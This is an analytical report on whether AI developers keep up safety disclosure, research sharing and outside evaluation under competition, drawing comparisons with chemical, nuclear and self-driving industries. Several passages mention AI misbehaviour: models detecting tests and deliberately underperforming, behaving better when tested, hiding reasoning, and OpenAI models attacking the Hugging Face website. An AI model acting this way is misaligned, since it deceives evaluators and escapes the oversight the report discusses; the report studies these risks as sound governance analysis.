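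King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using the emissions that plants reported to the US federal government. Both groups were getting cleaner, but the members improved more slowly. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had identified collective action problems in the Australian version of the programme.

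Membership was not a sign of faster progress, but the comparison doesn't prove that joining slowed anyone down. Companies with bad reputations had the most to gain from membership, and they may have been harder to clean up. Lenox lists this kind of adverse selection among the main difficulties of self-regulation, alongside free riding.

The association defended its record and changed the programme. Its representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to join a security programme with outside verification. The criticism may have contributed to these changes, but the attacks of September 2001 were probably a stronger reason for the security programme.

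Like the Responsible Care codes, AI companies' safety frameworks mostly commit a company to procedures. Many companies have adopted the frameworks, but Responsible Care was widely adopted too, so adoption alone is not a good measure of success.

### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American nuclear operators responded to a similar loss of public trust with a much stricter programme. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it badly damaged the industry. The federal regulator temporarily stopped issuing operating licences, and utilities with no connection to the plant were held responsible too. Before the end of the year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a nuclear power plant in the United States joined.

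Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared vulnerability. The public didn't distinguish between careful and careless operators, so a serious accident anywhere could have ended political support for nuclear power. Operators also share the financial risk, because the Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all the other reactors to help pay if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

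About every two years, the institute sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other companies. The team watches the operators, examines maintenance and training, and gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. The institute keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the heads of the member companies at a private annual meeting, where an executive whose plant got a bad grade has to face the people whose business it endangers. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades in setting premiums.

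This pressure wasn't always enough. The institute had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company acted only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in March 1987. The commission had learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints about the management to the company's board, and the top executives left in 1988.

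The United States hasn't had another nuclear accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, and its plants now have far fewer unplanned shutdowns. But the Commission tightened its own rules during the same period, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the institute.

### Published science in company laboratories

For much of the twentieth century, large companies such as AT&T, DuPont and IBM employed scientists who published their discoveries. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, 2018) reports that company scientists in a range of industries published less and less between 1980 and 2006. Investors also came to value a company's scientific research less, while the value they placed on its patents held steady.

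Arora and colleagues argue that doing research in-house had become less profitable for companies. They don't think the main cause was companies becoming more secretive about research they were still doing, and science had not become less useful for inventing things. In later work with Lia Sheer, Arora and Belenzon found that companies do more research when their own inventions draw on it and less when their rivals' inventions do. AT&T, which ran Bell Labs, could share the laboratory's discoveries freely because for decades it had a near-monopoly on American telephone service and few rivals who could use them against it.

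Companies' scientific publishing declined over decades, even though it was visible, brought prestige, and helped them recruit scientists. No company had to announce that it was abandoning the norm. The same could happen to AI safety research that helps rivals as much as the company that pays for it. Universities could take over much of the basic science that companies gave up, but outside researchers would have more trouble replacing safety work that requires access to unreleased models or details of how a company trains them.

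### Why self-driving car companies keep crash data to themselves

A race to the top may even make companies less willing to share data. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, asked why companies developing self-driving cars rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organizations who worked with such data. All agreed that sharing would be useful. One complained that the San Francisco Bay Area was full of self-driving cars collecting the same data over and over.

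The interviewees worried that the data would reveal how a company defines a dangerous situation, how it builds its models and where those models fail. For example, one company's engineers had learned to find crashes with cyclists or motorcyclists by searching for images of a person lying on the ground. A rival with access to the data could copy that idea for free. Preparing the data is also expensive. One company had 600 to 700 people labelling it. The interviewees also expected difficult questions about who was legally responsible for a crash. They didn't consider privacy a serious obstacle, because companies already blur faces.

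These companies compete on safety, as advocates of a race to the top would want. This gives them a reason to invest in safety, but also to keep what they learn secret. Each company's cars could become safer while every company still has to discover the same dangers separately.

Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited interviewees through personal contacts, covered only Western companies, and relied on what people said about their work. Still, people who agreed to be interviewed were probably more open than their colleagues, so the sample may understate the secrecy.

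Companies may be more willing to share tests than data. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies could help build common simulations for assessing safety, since each wants a say in the standards regulators and investors will use to judge it. Anthropic's release of its sycophancy test and of Petri fits this pattern, because both let rivals measure a problem without learning how Anthropic trains its models to avoid it.

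The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that a self-driving car company has to demonstrate safety before it can deploy its cars, but a language model developer does not. Safety knowledge is therefore probably a smaller commercial advantage in AI, and companies have less reason to hide it. That could change if customers and governments start demanding more evidence of safety, and companies might then do more safety work but publish less of it.

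### How AI development compares

| Case | Members | Who can see their conduct | Shared fate | Sanction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory groups with punishment | 4 | The whole group | Partial | Lost earnings | Contributions held up or rose |
| US nuclear operators | A few dozen companies at first | Inspectors and other executives | Strong | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, closure by the regulator | Has lasted since 1979 |
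| Responsible Care before 2002 | Nearly 200 | Mostly the company itself | Moderate | None | Members improved more slowly than others |
| Corporate science | Many | Anyone | Weak | None | Declined |
| Self-driving crash data | Many | Mostly the company itself | Moderate | Only for breaking reporting rules | Little sharing beyond the legal minimum |

The nuclear industry is the only one in the table that kept up a demanding common standard. It combined few members, conduct that peers could see, a shared fate and a credible sanction. One success isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most. Fehr and Gächter's extra sessions suggest that visibility does little without sanctions, and Responsible Care suggests that a shared fate does little without them either.

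Shared fate can even encourage free riding. As Lenox notes, the whole industry often bears the costs when companies fail to regulate themselves. Suppose an accident costs an industry 1,000 in lost reputation, spread evenly over its members. In an industry of 200 companies, the careless one bears only 5 but keeps everything it saved by being careless. In an industry of five, it bears 200. The other companies have good reason to want it punished in both cases, but a small group can organize this much more easily.

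AI development looks favourable in this respect, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. But the group is less stable than the nuclear operators were. A new reactor needs a licence and many years of construction, whereas xAI had a frontier model about two years after its founding in 2023. The nuclear institute's members also all answered to one national regulator, while AI developers are spread across countries whose governments see each other as rivals.

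A more serious difference is that American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they didn't compete for customers, and state regulators generally let them pass reasonable costs on to households. An operator could teach another how to run a reactor more safely without losing anything. Encouragingly, the institute survived when some electricity markets opened to competition in the 1990s, but electricity was still the same product whoever generated it. An AI developer that shares what it knows may be helping a rival take its customers, which is the same risk that the self-driving car companies fear.

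AI companies' conduct is also harder to inspect. A visitor to a control room can see whether the operators are awake, and engineers can count unplanned shutdowns. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model would behave well in situations that its developer didn't test. An inspector could more easily check how much time testers had, whether they could see the model's reasoning and whether managers overruled them, but would need the kind of access to staff and records that the nuclear institute's teams have.

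It is uncertain whether one AI company's failure hurts the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole industry. Smaller failures seem to hurt mainly the company responsible. When xAI's Grok praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025, people mostly blamed xAI, and the episode may have made its rivals look better. A company that expects to gain from its competitors' scandals has less reason to help prevent them.

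The chemical and nuclear industries each organized after their members learned from a disaster how much they depended on each other. AI companies would have to organize before a disaster, based on forecasts they disagree about. Some of the accidents they worry about would be much worse than Three Mile Island, so it would be very dangerous to wait for one before organizing.

AI companies also have no body that can sanction them the way the nuclear institute, its insurer and the regulator can together sanction an operator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurer, argues that a specialized insurer covering a few large developers could supply some of this pressure but is unlikely to emerge unless governments require it. At Peach Bottom, even inspectors with full access, years of evidence and the industry's backing couldn't get the management to change until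 the regulator closed the plant. An outside evaluator who finds similar problems at an AI company has to hope that its executives, staff or customers will listen.

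## Do companies still publish safety evaluations of their models?

Most leading American developers still publish safety results for their main models, and the longest documents keep getting longer. However, in 2025 several important ones came out late, and outsiders can't confirm that the published results describe the model customers use.

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page "model card" with each model they release, explaining what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. Developers have since started testing for more serious dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and these tests take more space to report. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 had forty pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than two hundred, according to *Silent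 Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026).

In an exchange in July 2026, David Rein, the lead author of a widely used science test for AI models, called publishing safety evaluations an important norm. Andy Jones, a researcher who has worked at Anthropic, listed the lengths of various safety documents, which ranged from 319 pages to none. Page counts are easy to compare, but they don't show whether a document came out in time to be useful or whether an outsider could verify its claims. Timing and verifiability are therefore worth assessing separately from whether a document exists and how long it is.

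### Late and missing documents in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a model card. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a card later that month, but Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, found it meager, according to Fortune.

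In the May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. The report was out by August 1, when the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) directed readers to it. British lawmakers had scrutinized the delay, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

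OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and told reporters that it wouldn't publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". The following month it launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with test results for several of its models, including GPT-4.1. xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated about six weeks after the model's launch. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report. Fortune compared the card in length and detail to Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

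Each of these companies eventually published some safety results, so the norm of publishing survived better than the norm of publishing on time. Late results are still useful to researchers and rivals, but much less useful to a customer deciding whether to adopt the model in its first week, or to a critic who would have argued against releasing it.

Google and OpenAI also narrowed what the norm covers. Google said it would publish its fuller report "once per model family", and OpenAI exempted a model by saying it wasn't at the frontier. The exemptions are partly reasonable, because running a full set of tests on every small variant would waste a lot of time. But Bankston pointed out that versions adapted for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. If Google tested only one model per family, outsiders might never see results for the versions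 most likely to cause trouble.

### The fall in the Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) provides the most systematic evidence of a decline in disclosure. It scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

Part of the fall in the average score comes from adding four companies that were new to the index and disclose little. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the fall would be 9 points instead of 17. Five companies included in the 2024 average were also missing in 2025.

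In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers also changed the indicators for the first time since the index began. They added new topics and set stricter requirements for several old ones to make sure that disclosures were useful. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could therefore have lost points.

The 2024 average was probably also an inflated baseline. In 2023 the researchers relied on information companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A company that stops cooperating can therefore lose points it gained mainly by submitting a report.

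Cooperation declined from 2024 to 2025, but part of the drop came from a change in which companies the researchers contacted. Of those contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025, when the researchers contacted 23 companies, including Chinese ones for the first time. The researchers scored nine companies in both years. All nine prepared reports in 2024, and seven did so again in 2025, while Mistral and Anthropic did not.

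Some companies did become less open. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, while Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five and Google six. The stricter indicators applied to every company, so they are unlikely to explain all of Meta's fall. There is also direct evidence of companies withdrawing information. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

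The index is a poor guide to safety evaluations because many of its indicators concern training data, computing power, and how customers use the models. A company could publish more safety results every year and still score lower because it disclosed less about where it gets its data. Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish evaluations of both abilities and risks, but described their methods too briefly for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

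### Chinese developers

Chinese companies don't publish safety results for most of their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarized a count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match safety results to a specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

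These figures show that disclosure is low, but they aren't evidence that it has declined. The count begins in 2021, when few developers published this kind of result, and it gives every release equal weight. A similar count of Google's or OpenAI's releases would probably also include many models with no results of their own, though surely not 96%.

The companies may also have tested models without telling the public. ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI policy, describes safety tests that CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, launched in April 2024 and has kept updating. Private testing can make a model safer, but rivals can't learn from unpublished results.

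Chinese developers' failure to publish safety evaluations could make the norm harder to maintain elsewhere. The Decoder reported in summer 2026 that Moonshot and Zhipu were approaching frontier performance. Samuel Marks criticized xAI by comparing it with the other major labs, and that comparison becomes less embarrassing for xAI as more major labs publish nothing.

### What the page counts measure

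The zero on Jones's list apparently refers to Google's Gemini 3.5. If any model card counts, the zero is wrong, because Google DeepMind's seven-page *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is dated May, two months before the exchange.

The zero is fair if only a full report on dangerous abilities counts. The Flash card has a few paragraphs on them and relies mostly on tests of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model hadn't reached any of Google's "critical capability levels", the thresholds at which the company considers a model capable of severe harm. Google reasoned that Flash had no meaningful new abilities in these areas and so was unlikely to reach the thresholds either. It ran additional tests only on cybersecurity, where earlier Gemini 3 models had come close enough to trigger an alert. This is a sensible way to save work if the two models are similar, but the card gives readers little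 evidence to judge whether they are.

Google had no report to publish on the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro that summer because the model wasn't publicly available. The Decoder cited a report that the model was months behind schedule. The next flagship to get a full report was Gemini 4 Argon in October. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also covers whether the model can detect when it is being tested and might deliberately underperform.

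The figure of 26 pages on Jones's list fits Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google released that report alongside a separate model card, which by its own account gave more essential information than earlier cards had. Within a year, Google published a report of about 26 pages, a seven-page card and a report of more than 90 pages. The length seems to depend mainly on how important Google thinks the model is. Google would have ranked very differently on Jones's list in October than it did in July.

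The top figure of 319 pages is plausible for a 2026 document, since the card for Claude Opus 4.7 already exceeds two hundred. A long card has room for unflattering experiments that a short one would leave out, but it can also contain a lot of marketing, as xAI's 41-page card for Grok 4.6 does. Few people will read 319 pages about a model that its developer may replace in a few months.

| Document | Length | What outsiders still can't tell |
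|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 system card | 40 pages | Which dated version of the model OpenAI tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro safety framework report | About 26 pages | Who the outside testers were |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash model card | 7 pages | How often the model broke Google's safety policies |
| Grok 4.6 model card | 41 pages | Whether its sycophancy score would hold up on a public test |
| Claude Opus 4.7 system card | Over 200 pages | Which of the figures on dangerous abilities describe the released model |

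The Flash card shows that a published number can still be hard to interpret. Google reported a change of 3.9 percentage points in text safety compared with the previous Flash model, which it counted as an improvement. It didn't give either model's score, so the rate of unsafe answers could have fallen from 5% to about 1% or from 40% to about 36%. Google also warned that the results couldn't be compared with those in earlier cards because it had improved its tests. Readers can't follow the trend across cards unless results from the old tests are published alongside the new ones.

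### Whether an outsider could check the claims

Abraham and Bucknall provide the best evidence that companies still publish safety evaluations, and also the strongest evidence that outsiders can't verify much of what is published. They examined nine companies that sell access to their models over the internet. All but Mistral and DeepSeek published safety results as numbers, and six compared the results with those of earlier versions.

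Seven out of nine probably overstates how common the practice is, because Abraham and Bucknall included only companies that already published some kind of safety document. They also scored each company at a single point in time, so their results can't show whether disclosure is getting better or worse. Still, their findings are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in disclosure.

Abraham and Bucknall then tried to trace each company's published results to the model it was serving to customers. To do this, an outsider would need to know exactly which version the company had tested, find that version among those on sale, and confirm that the company was serving it. None of the nine companies made this possible.

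GPT-5 fails at the first step because its system card doesn't say which dated version of the model produced the results. The card reports on "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic came closest to passing. It gives its recent models fixed identifiers and states that it tested the final version of Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a good way to estimate the worst case, though it leaves unclear how the released model performed.

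A model's behaviour can change even if its name doesn't. A company can change the hidden instructions a model receives, the filters around it, or the rules that decide which model answers a question. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Customers who use GPT-5 through Microsoft get default content filters that OpenAI doesn't apply to its direct customers, so a safety result from one service may not hold for the other.

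Companies could fix part of this fairly easily. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so the code changes whenever the contents do. An evaluator can record the code during a test and later check whether Replicate is still running the same version. Developers of closed models would need to adapt this method because they also run filters and other systems around the model, but they could at least name the tested version in the card.

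An outsider who can't trace the original results might try to repeat the tests, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict or could restrict this. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them, which could cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic used such a rule to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports said benchmarking was among the concerns.

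The outsider would also often lack the necessary details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published test results covering 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt's wording or how much randomness the model was allowed. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did.

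These omissions can affect the scores. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in about half the cases. The collection covers tests of all kinds, so safety results may be somewhat more or less consistent. But a difference of a few points could easily determine whether a model appears to have improved on its predecessor.

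Outside testing before release could offset some of these problems, because the testers examine the model themselves. Google reported that outsiders had tested Gemini 3 Pro before release, but didn't name them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that readers couldn't tell whether the testers were reputable, and suggested that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release. That would take little effort, and the testers wouldn't have to finish their full reports by then.

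### What rivals need from these documents

Most readers of a system card want to know how safe the model is. Researchers at other AI companies, who rely on these documents to follow each other's safety work, also want to know how the developer made it safe. Cotra argues that vague documents hold back the whole industry. For example, to adopt another company's method for monitoring a model, engineers need enough detail to rebuild the method on their own systems and test it there.

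This standard is more demanding than the one journalists applied to Google and xAI in 2025. A company can meet the journalists' standard by publishing a card with scores in it, but a score of 2% on a deception test is nearly useless to a rival. For a rival to benefit, the card would have to describe what the company tried, what failed, and how the successful method fits into the rest of its training.

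Cotra also thinks it's too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are usually too imprecise to prove or disprove. No company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have companies and outside investigators produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so readers can draw their own conclusions. The industry could then base common standards on what works.

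Publishing the evidence would also let scientists outside the industry contribute, which is hard now because they know so much less than company staff. Cotra expects outside scientists to weigh speed against safety differently, because a disaster would harm them too but they would gain much less from going faster.

Cotra's argument has weaknesses. She works for METR, which carries out the kind of investigation she recommends. Even METR withheld its prompts and code from a report on an incident involving OpenAI's models and the website Hugging Face. Publishing some details could help people get around a model's safeguards. The details most useful to a rival's safety team may also help its product team, since a technique that makes a model reliably follow instructions is commercially valuable. Self-driving car companies withhold crash data for much the same reason.

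But much of the missing information carries little of this risk. A company reveals no trade secret by naming the exact version it tested or by giving the previous model's score alongside the new one. If it describes a monitoring method that it abandoned because the method didn't work, it might save a rival months, but it probably wouldn't lose many customers as a result.

### How much of this competition explains

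The effect of competition is clearest in the restrictions on outside testing. Companies forbid customers to build competing products in order to protect themselves from rivals, but these terms also unintentionally discourage independent researchers. An exemption for good-faith safety research, which Abraham and Bucknall recommend, would remove much of this discouragement without helping rivals.

Competition is also a plausible reason companies describe their methods in so little detail, but the evidence is mostly indirect because they rarely explain why they leave something out. A researcher with a deadline may omit the prompt settings, and probably the version numbers too, simply because nobody asked for them.

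Faster releases make careful documentation harder. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's safety work on that model on October 13. Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Argon's successor as Google's strongest model. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the announcement largely invalidated his review of Argon's safety documents, although people couldn't yet use Carbon. No safety team can write a thorough 90-page report from scratch every two weeks, so if this pace continues, companies will have to rely more on tests of earlier models, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

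Rivalry is surely one reason for the pace, but Google's record shows that a company under pressure doesn't always disclose less. In the summer of 2026 Google was behind its rivals and eager to catch up, yet that autumn it published a far longer safety report than it had for Gemini 3 Pro. New legal duties in California and the European Union may be part of the reason. The report's title, "Safety & Security Report", resembles the name that the EU's code of practice gives to the reports it requires.

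Some competition even favours disclosure. The three highest scorers in the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can demand information before they sign a contract. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Openness seems to benefit these companies commercially.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, by contrast, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to get a high one. That would make sense if companies need some transparency to protect their reputations but customers don't pay for much more. They also conclude that a company's score mainly reflects how much it cares about transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that cares less about transparency will cut disclosure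 more when it becomes expensive.

The index fell partly because of new companies and stricter indicators, and competition doesn't explain that part of the fall. The SemiAnalysis count also doesn't show that competition ended a practice in China, since most Chinese developers had never adopted it.

A company that publishes a safety report in 2026 may be doing so simply to comply with the new laws. The lapses of spring 2025 are better evidence of what companies do voluntarily, since neither California nor the EU yet required these reports. Google and OpenAI both published more after journalists or lawmakers complained, which suggests that criticism can work even without a legal penalty, though Google at least had said it planned to publish more anyway. Meta faced similar criticism over Llama 4, but in December 2025 Stanford HAI still listed the model's missing technical report among the reasons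 for the company's fall in the index.

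## Do companies still share safety research and admit outside evaluators?

AI companies still share a lot of safety research, although current and former staff say the companies also withhold much of it. Outside evaluators got much closer access to the companies' work in 2026 than before, but the companies still control much of what evaluators can tell the public.

### Why a safety method is worth more when rivals copy it

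A company that invents a safety method and keeps it secret makes only its own models safer. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and one finds a method that halves its risk. If it keeps the method secret, the chance that at least one of the five causes a disaster falls from 9.6% to 8.7%. If all five use the method, the chance falls to 4.9%, a reduction about five times as large. The inventor benefits from sharing too, because a rival's disaster could harm its customers or bring new restrictions on the whole industry. The other four companies avoid paying to repeat the research.

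Copying can also make things worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to make models do what people want. It also turned language models into chatbots people would pay for, and the profits went into building more capable models. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites this as an example of how hard it is to separate safety research from research that speeds up the race.

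Companies keep some safety research secret for commercial reasons. A safety method can be a selling point, as it is for self-driving car companies, and a company that expects stricter laws may want to be the first able to comply. Companies also want to avoid embarrassment. If a method works but costs too much to run, publishing it invites critics to ask why the company doesn't use it. Publishing a danger that nobody can fix looks even worse, and might help someone who later sues the company show that it knew about the danger.

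Secrecy sometimes protects the public, as when a paper would show criminals how to get past a model's safeguards. Some researchers also worry that texts about misbehaving AI end up in training data and teach later models to misbehave. But according to the essay, most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished because writing papers takes time and many small engineering improvements don't seem worth a paper.

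Outsiders usually can't tell why a company hasn't published its safety research, since one that wants to protect an advantage can say that publishing would be dangerous or that its researchers were busy.

### What staff say about unpublished research

Most of the evidence that companies withhold safety research is anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk. Both may be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, which produces filters and procedures more often than papers.

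Gao also acknowledged being unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said he met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher, unnamed in the essay, said that approval to publish had become harder to get, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. In December 2025, WIRED reported a similar complaint from an economist leaving OpenAI's economic research team, who warned that the team was turning into an advocacy arm of the company.

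The clearest report of a new restriction is about Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. One employee said the company had stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against OpenAI, but a person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

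Google DeepMind's embargo could delay safety papers, although it doesn't single them out. A rival that reads about a safety method six months late may already have released several models without it.

Two Anthropic researchers gave a more favourable account. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These accounts don't show that Anthropic is more open than its rivals, because both researchers worked there when they spoke, while most of the critics of OpenAI and Google had left. Former employees are freer to complain and more likely to have had reason to.

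Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. That is a substantial amount of research, but the count can't show what share of their work the companies publish, because outsiders don't know how much work they do in total. A company that doubled its safety staff could publish more papers every year while withholding a larger share of its results.

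Secrecy also wastes the time of researchers outside the companies, who have to guess what the companies have already done. They may repeat that work, or neglect an obvious problem because they assume some company is working on it.

One argument against sharing safety research is that a company that can't copy its rivals' safety work has to build its own safety team, and that team will probably understand its methods better than one that copied them. The argument holds only if customers or regulators demand safety, because otherwise the company can go without a safety team.

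### What rivals share with each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's testers, and both published their findings at the end of August.

Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, including biological weapons. It also published a finding that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more mistakes.

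Anthropic said it took part because designing such tests involves too many choices for one team to explore. Each company benefited by learning about faults that its own tests had missed. Both also gave up little by taking part, because the models were already on sale and neither company had to reveal an unreleased product or explain how it trained its models.

When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude that summer, it told WIRED that OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests. Staff at both companies said they would like to repeat the exchange, but they announced no schedule. Regular exchanges before release would be more useful, because the results could still affect whether and how a company releases a model. They would also be much harder to arrange, because each company would have to show its main competitor an unreleased model.

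The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, passes information privately among its members, which makes that information a club good rather than a public good. In March 2025 these four companies signed an agreement to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities of frontier models. These abilities include model autonomy, meaning what a model can do without human direction.

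The agreement doesn't appear to cover solutions, such as ways to align a model or keep it under control. A company could therefore learn from a rival that models have begun to hide their reasoning, but not how the rival dealt with it. Warnings are easier to share because the companies face the same threats. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on the others', so every member gains from hearing about it early. A method that makes models more dependable, however, could win customers for the company that has it. Companies may also fear that antitrust regulators would object to closer cooperation. Public information doesn't show how binding the agreement is or how much the members tell each other.

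Companies also release tools. In addition to Anthropic's Petri, Google DeepMind has released Gemma Scope, which helps researchers see what happens inside its small open models. Anthropic has published software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer, which outsiders can use on open models from Google and Meta. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against whatever safety policy the user writes. These tools are of substantial use to outside researchers, but none of them shows how a company trains its best commercial models.

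Researchers from competing companies have also issued joint warnings. In July 2025, staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped write a paper that urged developers to preserve their ability to read models' reasoning. Publishing such a warning is easy, but acting on it could be hard, because a developer might have to give up a training method that improves the model but makes its reasoning unreadable.

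### What an outside evaluator needs

Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. For a long time, most of them tested nearly finished models briefly, just before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing is not enough.

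A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model could do damage during that time. Safety also depends on things that testers can't learn from the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers all its uses and what staff do when an alarm goes off. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research says the problem behind OpenAI models' attack on the website Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testers who saw only the final model couldn't have caught it.

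An evaluator needs access to unfinished and internal models, enough time, records of training and monitoring, and conversations with staff. It also needs the right to publish its findings and to report what the company refused to show it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes not owning shares in the company.

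Developers have mostly decided for themselves how much outside testing to allow. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups had to test its newest models to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3 before its planned release. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

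OpenAI gave a somewhat better account in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), stating that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had received early versions of o3 as well as candidates for the final release. These accounts are compatible, because a tester can have several versions of a model and still lack the time to examine them. METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple software around the model.

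Automation may well speed up simple tests, but it doesn't help much with problems testers find by working with a model for weeks. The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed the hurry on competition, and this is the clearest report of a company cutting a safety practice because of competition.

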